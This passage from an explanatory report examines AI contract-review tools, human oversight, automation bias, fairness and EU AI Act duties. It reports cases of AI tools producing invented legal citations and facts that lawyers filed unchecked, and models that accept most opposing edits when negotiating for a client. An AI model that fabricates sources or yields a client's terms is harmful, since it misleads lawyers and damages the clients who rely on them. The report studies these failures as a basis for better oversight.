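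There are reasons for some caution about the trial. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), gives a planned sample of 153. The entry dates from December 2024, after the experiment had ended in early November, so it can't prove that the researchers chose their measures in advance. The headline productivity gains of 50% to 130% also rely on students' own reports of their working times, since the trial measured productivity as quality divided by time.

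More importantly, the trial compared students with AI to students without it, and did not test the AI alone. It therefore shows that AI can improve people's work, but not whether people improve the AI's work. The experiment on non-disclosure agreements compared people using AI with the AI alone, and found that people did not improve its work. Both results can be true. If people scored 70% unaided, a tool scored 89% alone and the two together scored 79%, the first kind of study would show a nine-point gain and the second a ten-point loss.

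A firm needs the first comparison to decide whether to give its lawyers a tool, and the second to decide whether to make them approve the tool's findings. There is much less evidence on contracts for the second comparison.

### Automation bias and nominal sign-off

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. It may explain why reviewers of the non-disclosure agreements so often made the same mistakes as the model, but misleading clauses or faulty official answers would produce the same pattern.

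Lay readers checking facts from science articles missed more than twice as many errors when they had a model's written justification as when they had the full article. The tool's answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the readers were given to read.

Skill doesn't seem to remove the problem. Minnesota Law Magazine describes another trial, in which about 100 law students wrote a legal analysis without AI and then used AI to revise it. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse, apparently by replacing good text with the tool's suggestions.

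Nominal sign-off means that a person formally approves work without examining it. The June 2026 *Sanctions Order* in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes several examples. The case was a dispute over a lawyer's fees, and the errors were invented precedents in court briefs, not contract terms. According to the order, three briefs cited six cases that the court could not find. An out-of-state lawyer drafted and signed each brief, and a local lawyer also signed it. None of the four lawyers, two on each side, had verified the citations.

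The city's briefs came from a partner at the Texas firm with the written verification policy. Most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI, and the court also found that she knew the tool was not designed for Mississippi law, but she filed its output without checking it. Her local colleague had previously let her add his signature to documents he had not read, and he did not know she was filing these briefs. The local lawyer on the other side had discussed the substance of the drafts but had not looked up the cases. The court warned of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

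All four had the authority to stop a filing and the training to look up a case. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much checking was enough. That is a fair criticism of many policies, but it doesn't really explain this failure, because the partner checked nothing and could have ignored more detailed instructions just as easily.

Personal consequences did not reliably change behaviour either. The court fined the lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each and removed all four from the case, leaving both clients to find new lawyers. The drafter on the other side had apologised at a hearing in January 2026, but in March she filed documents with invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

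*Johnson v. Dunn*, a case about Alabama's prisons, followed a similar course. The false citations were in two routine motions, the kind of document a busy lawyer is perhaps least inclined to check. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* concludes from the case that a firm's rules offer no protection when individual lawyers ignore their duty to verify.

Software can enforce some review steps that would otherwise depend on reviewers following a policy. A contract tool could keep the send button locked until the reviewer has opened every clause cited in a liability finding. This would have stopped the partner in *Withers*, because the cited cases did not exist and could not be opened. It would help less with clause 18, because a reviewer can open a clause without understanding it, and the tool may never have cited that clause.

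### Whether checking uses up the time saved

People skip checks partly because checking takes time, and they usually bought the tool to save time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value to a lawyer is often negligible. The University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) presents this as a hypothesis.

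Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument offers no new empirical evidence. It adds that practitioners use AI for parts of a file, so a tool that is useless for research may still help with other parts. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to check, from core legal work, which takes a lot.

The stakes are only part of the explanation. It also matters how checking an answer compares with producing it. Let *T* be the time a lawyer needs to do the task unaided, *v* the time to check the tool's answer and *f* the time to fix a wrong one. If the lawyer catches every error, the tool saves time when

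*v* + (1 − *a*)*f* < *T*

Suppose finding a notice period takes four minutes unaided, checking a linked quotation takes 30 seconds and fixing an error takes four minutes. With a tool that is 95% accurate, the lawyer spends an average of 42 seconds instead of four minutes. Now suppose the tool reports that a contract contains no uncapped indemnity. Confirming this means reading the contract, which might take half an hour, as long as doing the job without the tool. Yuvaraj's argument therefore holds when the lawyer has to confirm that a term is missing, but not when the lawyer only has to check a quotation.

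People have worked faster with AI in experiments. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with or without AI-generated highlighting, and the highlighting cut the time they needed by 30%. The students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues also worked faster with AI, but they decided for themselves how much to check. Law360 reports that their work contained 11 invented facts or sources when they used o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI, in about 250 assignments per condition. Thorough checking would have removed at least some of the 11 but taken longer, so part of the measured saving was probably time that students should have spent checking.

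Williams lists what a lawyer can do when a tool's output takes a lot of work to verify. The lawyer can turn down the work, do it without the tool, redo everything, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. The lawyer can also split the task and use the tool only for the parts that are easy to verify. Splitting the task suits contracts well. A tool can extract the dates, parties and payment terms from an agreement while a lawyer reads the liability provisions in full. The lawyer still saves time after checking the output properly, though less than the vendor promised in its demonstration.

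### Testing the reviewers

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways a firm can assess whether its human review works. A checklist records whether reviewers have had training and whether a stop button exists. In an empirical test, reviewers supervise the system for a set period, and the errors they detect and correct are counted. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that catches no errors may still pass. Empirical tests are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive.

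Planting errors is probably the most direct test for contract work. A senior lawyer inserts known mistakes into the tool's findings and counts how many the reviewers correct, which estimates *c*. Real errors are too rare for this if the tool is good. A reviewer who checks 50 findings a week from a 98% accurate tool sees about one error in that time, and nobody knows which finding it is. The planted mistakes should include omissions, such as a liability finding with clause 18 deleted from its list of exceptions. There should also be enough of them for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78%. Using copies of old contracts ensures that no planted mistake reaches a customer, though reviewers may pay more attention if they know it is a drill.

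Random audits check for errors that reviewers let through. A second lawyer rechecks a random sample of approved findings without seeing the first lawyer's decision, because the audit could otherwise become another nominal sign-off. If a random sample of 150 approved findings contains no errors, the error rate among all approved findings is probably below 2%. The audit should also sample rejected findings, because approved ones alone can't show how many correct findings reviewers rejected.

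Having reviewers judge before they see the tool's answer tackles automation bias more directly. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes document-evaluation software that makes reviewers complete their own assessment first. It then shows both assessments side by side, highlights the differences and logs what the reviewers do. The paper demonstrates the software on the review of one academic paper and does not measure whether the reviewers' accuracy improved. With this approach, reviewers do the whole job themselves before they get any help. A firm could limit the extra work by hiding the tool's answer for only one finding in 20, chosen at random. A senior lawyer could then settle the cases where the reviewer and the tool differ.

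Override logs take the least work to collect because the software can record every change automatically, but they are easy to misread. As Williams notes, a high acceptance rate may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. The tool's tested error rate helps distinguish the two. Suppose a tool is wrong on 10% of findings of a certain kind, and reviewers changed 20 of the last 2,000. About 200 of those findings were probably wrong, so the reviewers fixed at most about a tenth of the errors. If they had changed 500, at least about 300 of the changes would have been to findings that were already right.

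The log should also record a short reason for each change. If several lawyers reject the same kind of finding because the tool ignored an exception in a later clause, the firm should change the playbook rule or report the fault to the vendor, so that other lawyers do not have to keep correcting it.

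## Fairness between parties and across contracts

Tests of a tool and its reviewers usually produce averages, which don't show whose contracts the mistakes affect. People mean different things when they ask whether a contract tool is fair. They may want it to be equally accurate for every type of contract, language and legal system. They may want it to favour neither party, or to recognise terms that the law treats as unfair, such as a clause that lets a website change its terms without telling users. Or they may be asking who can get a reliable tool and afford to check it. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might find uncapped indemnities equally well in every language but advise tenants less firmly than landlords.

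### Equal accuracy across contracts

Suppose a company runs a tool over 1,000 agreements to find uncapped indemnities. 800 of the agreements are supply contracts of a familiar type, and 200 are distribution agreements from countries whose contracts the vendor rarely sees. In each group, one agreement in ten contains the clause. The tool's recall, the share of those clauses it finds, is 95% for the supply contracts and 70% for the distribution agreements.

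| | Familiar | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With the clause | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Missed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% | 90% |

The vendor can truthfully report that the tool finds 90% of clauses overall. But the tool is six times as likely to miss a clause in the unfamiliar agreements, which make up a fifth of the total and contain three-fifths of the misses. Within the company, the risk falls mainly on the overseas business that signed those agreements, and its managers see the same 90% figure as everybody else. A small firm that handles only distribution agreements is worse off, because the tool finds only 70% of the clauses in its contracts.

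Overall recall can also rise while recall on the minority of unfamiliar agreements falls. If an update raises recall to 98% on the familiar agreements but cuts it to 65% on the others, overall recall rises to 91.4%.

Disclosing recall separately for each group would expose the problem only if the vendor has tested enough of the less common contracts. If a tool finds 14 of 20 clauses in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on similar agreements is roughly 48% to 85%. Narrowing that interval to about ten points either way would require about 80 clauses. If one distribution agreement in ten contains the clause, lawyers would have to label about 800 agreements to find that many.

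Gaps of this size are plausible. When Arbel and Hoffman asked models to predict hidden clauses, the models chose correctly 95% of the time for credit facilities and 76% for employment agreements, though each type included only a few contracts. Models can also miss risks created by local law. *XLaw-JP-27B* gives the example of a Japanese trademark licence, where misuse by the licensee lets anyone ask for the registration to be cancelled. The small Japanese model wrote a fluent review about royalties, scope and quality control but missed the risk that the clause was meant to address.

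### Partiality to a client and hidden defaults

A lawyer's tool should normally favor the lawyer's client. *Artificial Incompetence?* (Snell, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT advises different clients, cites the American Bar Association's model rules, which call for lawyers to act "with zeal in advocacy upon the client's behalf". A supplier's lawyer who sets up a tool to push for low liability caps knows that the tool is partial and can change it. The customer can hire a lawyer to argue for higher caps.

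None of that is true of a hidden default. If a model favours customers because of something in its training, the supplier's lawyer gets weaker advice from a tool meant to help the supplier. If both parties use the same model, the same bias affects both sides of the negotiation. A tool that two parties use together, for example to propose a compromise, shouldn't favour either of them.

Snell gave GPT-4 Turbo thirty standard clauses from a commercial lease, one at a time, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it would advise its client to renegotiate. For each clause, she varied only the description of the client, who was an individual, a small private company, a large public company or a nonprofit. She then averaged the five most likely answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, when the client was an individual and the clause described the premises, the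 model gave 25 a probability of 79%, 50 a probability of 11% and 75 a probability of 7%. Including two less likely answers, the weighted average was 31.7.

For most clauses the type of client made little difference, but several scored ten or twenty points higher for the small company than for the individual, and one scored over thirty points higher. None scored ten or more points higher for the individual. Snell concludes that ChatGPT discriminates against individuals. The scores may instead reflect an assumption that companies have more bargaining power, but the prompt included nothing about that, and an individual signing a business lease has at least as much to lose. The experiment used one prompt and a model that was already old in February 2025, so the result is a reason to test current tools but doesn't show how they perform.

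RedlineBench, a negotiation benchmark from micro1 and Crosby, tested newer models by having them mark up software agreements on behalf of either a start-up selling the software or its much larger customers.

| Model | Score for the start-up | Score for the large customer | Edits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.2% | 52.9% | 27.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43.2% | 51.3% | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.0% | 47.3% | 15.1 |
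| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 48.7% | 10.8 |

All four did worse for the start-up. This doesn't prove that they favour big companies, because the start-up's lawyer had the harder job of protecting it while negotiating from a weak position, without losing the deal. Attorneys also wrote separate scoring criteria for each side.

The models' responses to the other side's edits are stronger evidence of a hidden default. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. In one of the three scenarios, the start-up had to win the deal on almost any terms, which partly excuses giving in, but the pattern also appeared in the other two.

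Some of this may be passivity rather than agreeableness. A tool that did nothing would leave every edit in place, passing all the "accept" criteria and failing all the "reject" ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which made the fewest edits, had the largest gap between the two, and GPT-5.5, which made nearly as many as the attorneys' 29.5, had the smallest. Either way, the party that sent the last round of changes benefits. A small supplier relying on such a tool would give away terms to any customer that asked for them. (Crosby sells contract review, so it has some interest in showing that models fall short of attorneys.)

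A default can also favour one view of what contracts are for. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports 158,388 answers from five models to a classic problem in which a party could earn more by breaking a contract, even after fully compensating the other side. On the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, so arithmetic errors do not explain the difference.

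Telling the models which party they represented didn't reliably help. Instructing them to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of advice to breach by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's rate was 100% with or without the instruction. Rizner, who works for the legal technology company Filevine, recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use. However, a client learns very little from a model's name unless somebody has also published how that model tends to advise.

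Market-standard terms can also act as a hidden default. Models do better when a clause follows the usual default. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote three contracts to favour the other side, accuracy in predicting the hidden terms fell from 88% to 60%. The party with the most to lose is the one that bargained for something unusual, such as a small supplier that accepted a lower price in return for an exception to a standard indemnity.

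Swapping the parties is a simple way to look for hidden defaults. Arbel and Hoffman asked models, in separate sessions, whether one party should win a dispute and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the result depended on which party the question named. Another check is to change the wording. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes German and Polish contract clauses and words the question of whether each is invalid or abusive in several ways, including "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?". A contract tool's disclosure could describe both tests and give the counts.

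### Detectors of unfair consumer terms

A contract term can be legally unfair even if a lawyer drafted it well for the client. The European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that a business did not individually negotiate with a consumer. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The test does not apply to the main subject of the contract or the adequacy of the price, as long as those terms are in plain language (*The Perfect Match?*, 2025).

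Researchers have been trying to automate part of this assessment for years. *CLAUDETTE* (2018) presented a machine-learning detector of potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. The software learned from 50 sets of terms in which legal experts had marked eight kinds of these clauses. Users could submit terms to a website that highlighted suspect clauses but did not explain why it had flagged them.

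Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks*, tried to explain why clauses were unfair. They expanded the collection to 100 sets of terms and concentrated on five difficult categories. About 11% of the 21,063 sentences contained a clause that the experts considered clearly or potentially unfair. The researchers also listed possible legal reasons for each category, from seven for unilateral changes to 28 for termination. One was that the provider could end the contract without stating grounds.

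Their system, a memory network, compares a clause with each reason on the list and gives the reason a weight between 0 and 1 for how well it matches. It combines the weighted reasons with the clause to decide whether the clause is unfair. The reasons with the highest weights serve as the explanation. In the more successful version, training also penalised the network for ranking other reasons above those the experts had chosen.

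This improved detection over the original CLAUDETTE method in four of the five categories, but the gain was large only for arbitration clauses, where F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.53. The explanations were less impressive. The table compares how often the network's top reason matched one of the experts' reasons with how often the most common reason in that category would have matched if it were always given.

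| Category | Network's top reason correct | Always giving the commonest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral changes | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Arbitration | 74.1% | 69.8% |
| Termination | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Content removal | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Limits on liability | 32.1% | 67.6% |

The comparison is rough because the middle column covers only the clauses for which the network used a reason, which for liability were 17% of the unfair clauses. Still, a consumer who read a well-phrased reason for a termination flag would have learned no more than from the same label printed on every termination flag.

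Later models find more of the unfair clauses but raise many false alarms. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an expanded CLAUDETTE collection of 9,414 clauses, 11% of them unfair. Five OpenAI models given only instructions had recall of 89% to 92% and precision of 29% to 43%. BERT, an older and much smaller model trained on the collection, scored 89% on both. The paper concludes that prompting alone is not precise enough for production use.

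Most of that difference in precision comes from the test sets. The paper describes a single test set, but its accuracy figures are possible only if about half of BERT's test clauses were unfair, compared with 11% for the prompted models. The same figures imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 12% of fair clauses and the best prompted model, o3-mini, about 15%. In 1,000 ordinary clauses, 110 of them unfair, BERT would find 98 of the unfair ones and wrongly flag about 102 fair ones, for a precision of 49%, only slightly better than o3-mini's 43%.

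*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that other researchers have applied detectors to new languages. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) worked at a much larger scale, using language models to look for unfavourable financial terms on shopping websites. It found at least one kind on about 42% of the sites it examined, and less popular sites were more likely to have them. This method assumes that nobody has reworded the terms to avoid detection, which may stop being true if regulators start to use such tools.

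A model that can spot an unfair clause can't necessarily repair it. Wardas (2026), in *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, recommends separate systems for the two tasks because models' relative performance differs between them. For some purposes, researchers still review terms by hand. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) does this for the consumer terms of six generative AI services.

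These detectors are a poor guide to fairness in contracts between businesses, which the European test does not cover. *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023) noted that earlier work had concentrated on consumers. In a negotiated supply agreement, one party may have paid for a clause that favours it.

### Explanations and overrides

An explanation can make a biased result look principled. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares how language models turn legal rules into formal logic, including the rule on terms that were "not individually negotiated". Under the Directive, a term always counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. Under a separate sentence, a business that claims it negotiated a standard term must prove it. GLM-5.1 treated either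 condition as enough, while Kimi-K2.5 required both.

A consumer may have a pre-printed contract whose seller has never claimed to have negotiated any of it. GLM-5.1's version protects this consumer, as the Directive's wording seems to require. If Kimi-K2.5's version treats the second condition as unmet, the consumer loses that protection. Both versions would produce a neat list of steps citing the right article, so a reader would notice the problem only by checking the "and" against the Directive.

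Bias between clients is even harder to see in an explanation, because each explanation covers one case. Suppose a tool tells an individual tenant that a repair clause is "standard and acceptable" and tells a company that the same clause is "negotiable, given its cost". Each statement may be defensible on its own. The unfairness shows only when someone compares the two, and neither client will see the other's advice. A vendor can check for this bias by running the same clause for different clients and comparing both the recommendations and the reasons.

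Overrides can correct some of these biases. A lawyer who knows that a tool concedes terms too easily can restore them and add a playbook rule to prevent a repeat. But rejecting the tool's findings won't recover the six indemnities it missed in the distribution agreements. At half an hour each, reading the 200 distribution agreements would take 100 hours and could recover all six, while reading the 800 familiar agreements would take 400 hours and could recover four. A firm that knew only the overall 90% figure would have no reason to start with the distribution agreements.

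Reviewers can also introduce bias. Suppose a tool finds 95% of uncapped indemnities for every supplier, but a reviewer dismisses one in five correct flags on contracts with long-standing suppliers. Recall after review falls to 76% for those suppliers and stays near 95% for new ones. The experiment on non-disclosure agreements measured how often reviewers changed correct answers but not which party the changes favoured, so it is unclear how common this bias is. A firm can check for it by comparing its override log and random audit results across counterparties.

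### Who can afford to check

Testing a tool takes much the same amount of work however many contracts a firm reviews, which puts small firms at a disadvantage. Labelling the 800 distribution agreements needed for a reasonable estimate of recall would take about 400 hours. Spread over a year's agreements, that adds less than two and a half minutes to each for a company that reviews 10,000 a year. For a lawyer who reviews 200 a year, it adds two hours to each, four times as long as reading the agreement without the tool. That lawyer would also need four years to receive 800 agreements.

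Large organisations also struggle to evaluate their AI tools. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working. These organisations can at least hire someone to find out. In court work, Williams argues, institutions have passed evaluation to the people least able to do it. Legal aid programmes are told to track their own error rates, and people without lawyers can face the same duty as attorneys to review AI-assisted filings. Williams found no research on whether unrepresented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

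The same problem probably exists for contracts. A sole trader who asks a chatbot about a supplier's terms is unlikely to notice if the answer leaves out an exception, and has no judge or opposing lawyer who might point it out, as a litigant would. A trader dealing with a company that uses a contract tool has even less control, because the trader did not choose the tool and has not seen its error rates.

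Access to good models is also uneven, though perhaps less so than access to checking. *XLaw-JP-27B* describes a model for organisations that cannot send client documents to an outside service. The model runs on a single graphics card, which costs about $1,360 a month if rented around the clock. It scored 24% on contract review, compared with 47.5% for the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. The true gap may be smaller, because Claude Opus 5.5 also prepared the checklists and graded the answers. Two other open models, both specialised in Japanese, scored about 17%. *ContractEval* likewise found that proprietary models performed more evenly than open ones in tests on English-language commercial contracts.

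Small firms, however, don't necessarily need expensive legal software. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all seven tools built for lawyers in a drafting comparison. A sole practitioner can therefore get drafts about as good as a large firm's but is less able to tell which ones are wrong.

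Sharing the tests would help more than telling each user to be careful. If 200 small firms split the 400 hours of labelling, each would contribute two hours. A bar association or consumer organisation could run the project and publish the miss rates by contract type and by party. It could use public contracts so that nobody had to disclose client documents. It would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever vendors changed their models.

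## What law and professional rules require of contract tools

Few vendors are likely to publish miss rates by contract type unless a customer or a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI systems to declare the system's accuracy and let a person override the system only for listed high-risk uses, which don't include ordinary contract review. For most contract tools, the binding duties fall mainly on the lawyer who uses the software, not on the vendor.

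### When a contract tool counts as high-risk

Annex III to the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive. Reviewing a commercial contract for a client is not on it. The entry for courts does not cover tools for the parties and their lawyers, because parties and lawyers do not act on the judge's behalf.

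Whether a contract tool is classed as high-risk under the AI Act depends on the intended purpose set by its provider, the company that puts the tool on the market under its own name. That purpose includes what the provider promises in sales material, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A vendor that advertises a contract tool to arbitrators may therefore bring it within the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if nearly all its customers are in-house lawyers.

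Applied to contract work, the list and the draft guidelines lead to roughly these results:

| Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A lawyer reviews a supply agreement for a client | No |
| A party's lawyer prepares arguments about the agreement | No |
| An arbitrator asks what a disputed clause means | Yes |
| A mediator helps the parties reach a voluntary settlement | Usually no |
| An employer decides whose contract to end | Yes |
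| A bank scores a consumer before offering a loan agreement | Yes |
| A bank scores a company from its accounts | No |

Whether a contract tool is high-risk can depend on who uses it, even when the question is the same. Suppose the supplier in the invented supply agreement loses the customer's data, and the dispute over clause 18, the exception to the liability cap, goes to arbitration. An ordinary contract tool is not high-risk when the customer's lawyer asks it whether clause 18 prevails, but a tool sold to arbitrators for answering such questions is high-risk when an arbitrator asks it, because it helps to interpret the facts and the law for someone whose award binds the parties.

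Software that gives a judge or arbitrator simpler help can fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives the example of software that extracts the names of parties and their lawyers from a claim. Another example is software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft does not address, which can be exempt if it does not suggest how to address them. By analogy, a tool that flagged an arbitrator's failure to mention clause 18 in a draft might be exempt, but one that suggested what clause 18 means would not be.

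A tool used in mediation or another alternative to court falls within the list depending on whether the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An outcome that binds only one of them, such as a trader in a consumer complaint, is enough. National law determines whether an outcome has legal effects, and parties can sometimes have a mediated agreement made enforceable, so a vendor selling to mediators can't assume that its tool is outside the list. Separately, recent amendments to European rules on consumer disputes require that parties be told when automated means help decide the outcome, and give them a right to human review.

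In employment, Annex III covers recruitment and decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion and termination. A tool that checks whether a company's standard employment contract contains a notice period should not be covered, but one that recommends which employees receive worse terms, or which contracts to end, would be. Splitting the work between modules does not avoid the rules. If one AI agent extracts notice periods and another uses them to choose whom to dismiss, the European Commission would assess the two together.

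The credit entry covers natural persons (people, not companies). It therefore doesn't cover a tool that reads a company's accounts before a loan, even when the company's owner guarantees the loan, because the company receives the money. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons in their business activity, but one of its examples places scoring the owner of an unincorporated business outside the entry if the system uses only business data. A lender whose contract tool also looks at the trader's personal finances should assume that the entry applies.

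### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

Under the Commission's draft, a mandatory human sign-off does not take a tool off the high-risk list, because a reviewer does not change what the tool is for. A tool that advises an arbitrator on the meaning of clause 18 is high-risk whether the arbitrator studies the advice or copies it into the award. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a tool is classified as high-risk.

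Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The exemption covers, for example, a tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or one that improves work a person has already finished. The reviewer's role may help to show that the task is preparatory, but writing "a lawyer must approve all outputs" into the instructions is not enough on its own. A system that profiles people can't qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information required.

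This rule is sensible because there is little evidence that human review reliably corrects a contract tool's errors. If adding a nominal reviewer could change a product's classification, vendors of the riskiest products would have the strongest incentive to add one.

The European Commission published the guidelines as a consultation draft on 19 May 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. A vendor making a decision now should check for the final version, since the draft's examples may change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

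A customer also becomes the provider, and takes over the provider's duties, if it changes a contract tool's intended purpose in a way that makes the tool high-risk, for example by adapting it to choose whom to dismiss. The original vendor must then help with documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that customers must not convert the tool to a high-risk use. Many vendors will presumably include that prohibition in their terms, and a customer that ignores it would have to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's help.

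### What high-risk tools will have to do

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if they are substantially modified afterwards, and systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. How long an older arbitration tool stays outside the rules could therefore depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

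Article 13 requires instructions that help the deployer (the Act's term for an organisation using the system) interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance. Article 15 requires the instructions to include the tool's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics.

That is the closest the Act comes to requiring a published miss rate, but Article 15 does not specify recall, or separate figures for each task and contract type. A provider could try to declare 95.7% overall accuracy for the invented tool that missed one uncapped indemnity in ten. A regulator could answer that overall accuracy is not the relevant metric for finding rare clauses, but would have no agreed standard to cite. According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October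 2026), European standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the tool, suspend its use if it appears to present certain serious risks, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Six months is short for contract work, where a bad clause may not cause trouble for years. If an arbitration body deleted its logs after the minimum period and a party later challenged an award, the body might be unable to reconstruct how the tool had influenced the award.

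An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. A deployer must tell individuals when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

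Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. But it requires an account of the decision rather than of the model's internal workings, so an employer could explain that a tool had ranked the contract for termination and that a manager had accepted the ranking because of two missed targets. This would help the employee contest the decision, but it would not show whether the model's stated reasons for the ranking reflected how it actually produced it.

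### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Unusually, the article also names a psychological tendency, requiring providers to supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the full text.

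A regulator would find it hard to enforce a requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias. It can check whether the software displays a warning or the vendor supplies a training video, but it can't easily find out what a reviewer was thinking when approving the 200th finding of the day. Awareness is also a modest goal, since an arbitrator who knows about automation bias may still accept the tool's reading of a clause because it sounds right and the award is due tomorrow.

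The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which has less influence than the deployer over the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and decides whether a slow reviewer gets into trouble. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to use competent and properly supported overseers, but it does not mention automation bias or specify how much time counts as support.

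The Act is more concrete about certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14 forbids the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An authority can check whether two people did so. A similar rule for an arbitration tool might require the arbitrator to record a provisional reading of a disputed clause before seeing the tool's. Article 14 does not require this, but a future standard could recommend it.

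The awareness requirement still makes it harder for a provider to blame overreliance entirely on the user, and it gives an authority grounds to ask what the provider did about the problem. The provider could answer much better with results from planted-error tests than with a warning label.

### Duties that reach ordinary contract tools

Article 4 on AI literacy applies to providers and deployers whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers a law firm that uses an ordinary contract tool. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Since the July 2026 amendment, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lewis Silkin reads this as requiring them to document training and awareness programmes, but not to certify anyone's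 competence.

A firm could meet its duty under Article 4 and still have lawyers who check nothing. The partner in *Withers*, for example, filed invented cases despite her courses on AI. More specific training would help contract reviewers, such as practice on agreements where the tool is known to miss exceptions, but Article 4 does not require it.

Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for some older systems. It affects contract work in a few situations:

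- A tool that negotiates by chat or email must inform the people it deals with that they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider has to build this in. A tool that only prepares drafts for a lawyer to send does not interact with the other side.
- Software that generates text must mark it in a machine-readable form. There is an exception for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the user's text. Correcting the punctuation of an indemnity would fall within it, but writing a new one probably would not.
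- Users must visibly label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A private supply agreement is not that kind of publication.

European law does not generally require a company to tell its counterparty that AI drafted a clause. A machine-readable mark is meant for software, and a lawyer reading the contract on paper will not see it.

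### Contract decisions about a person

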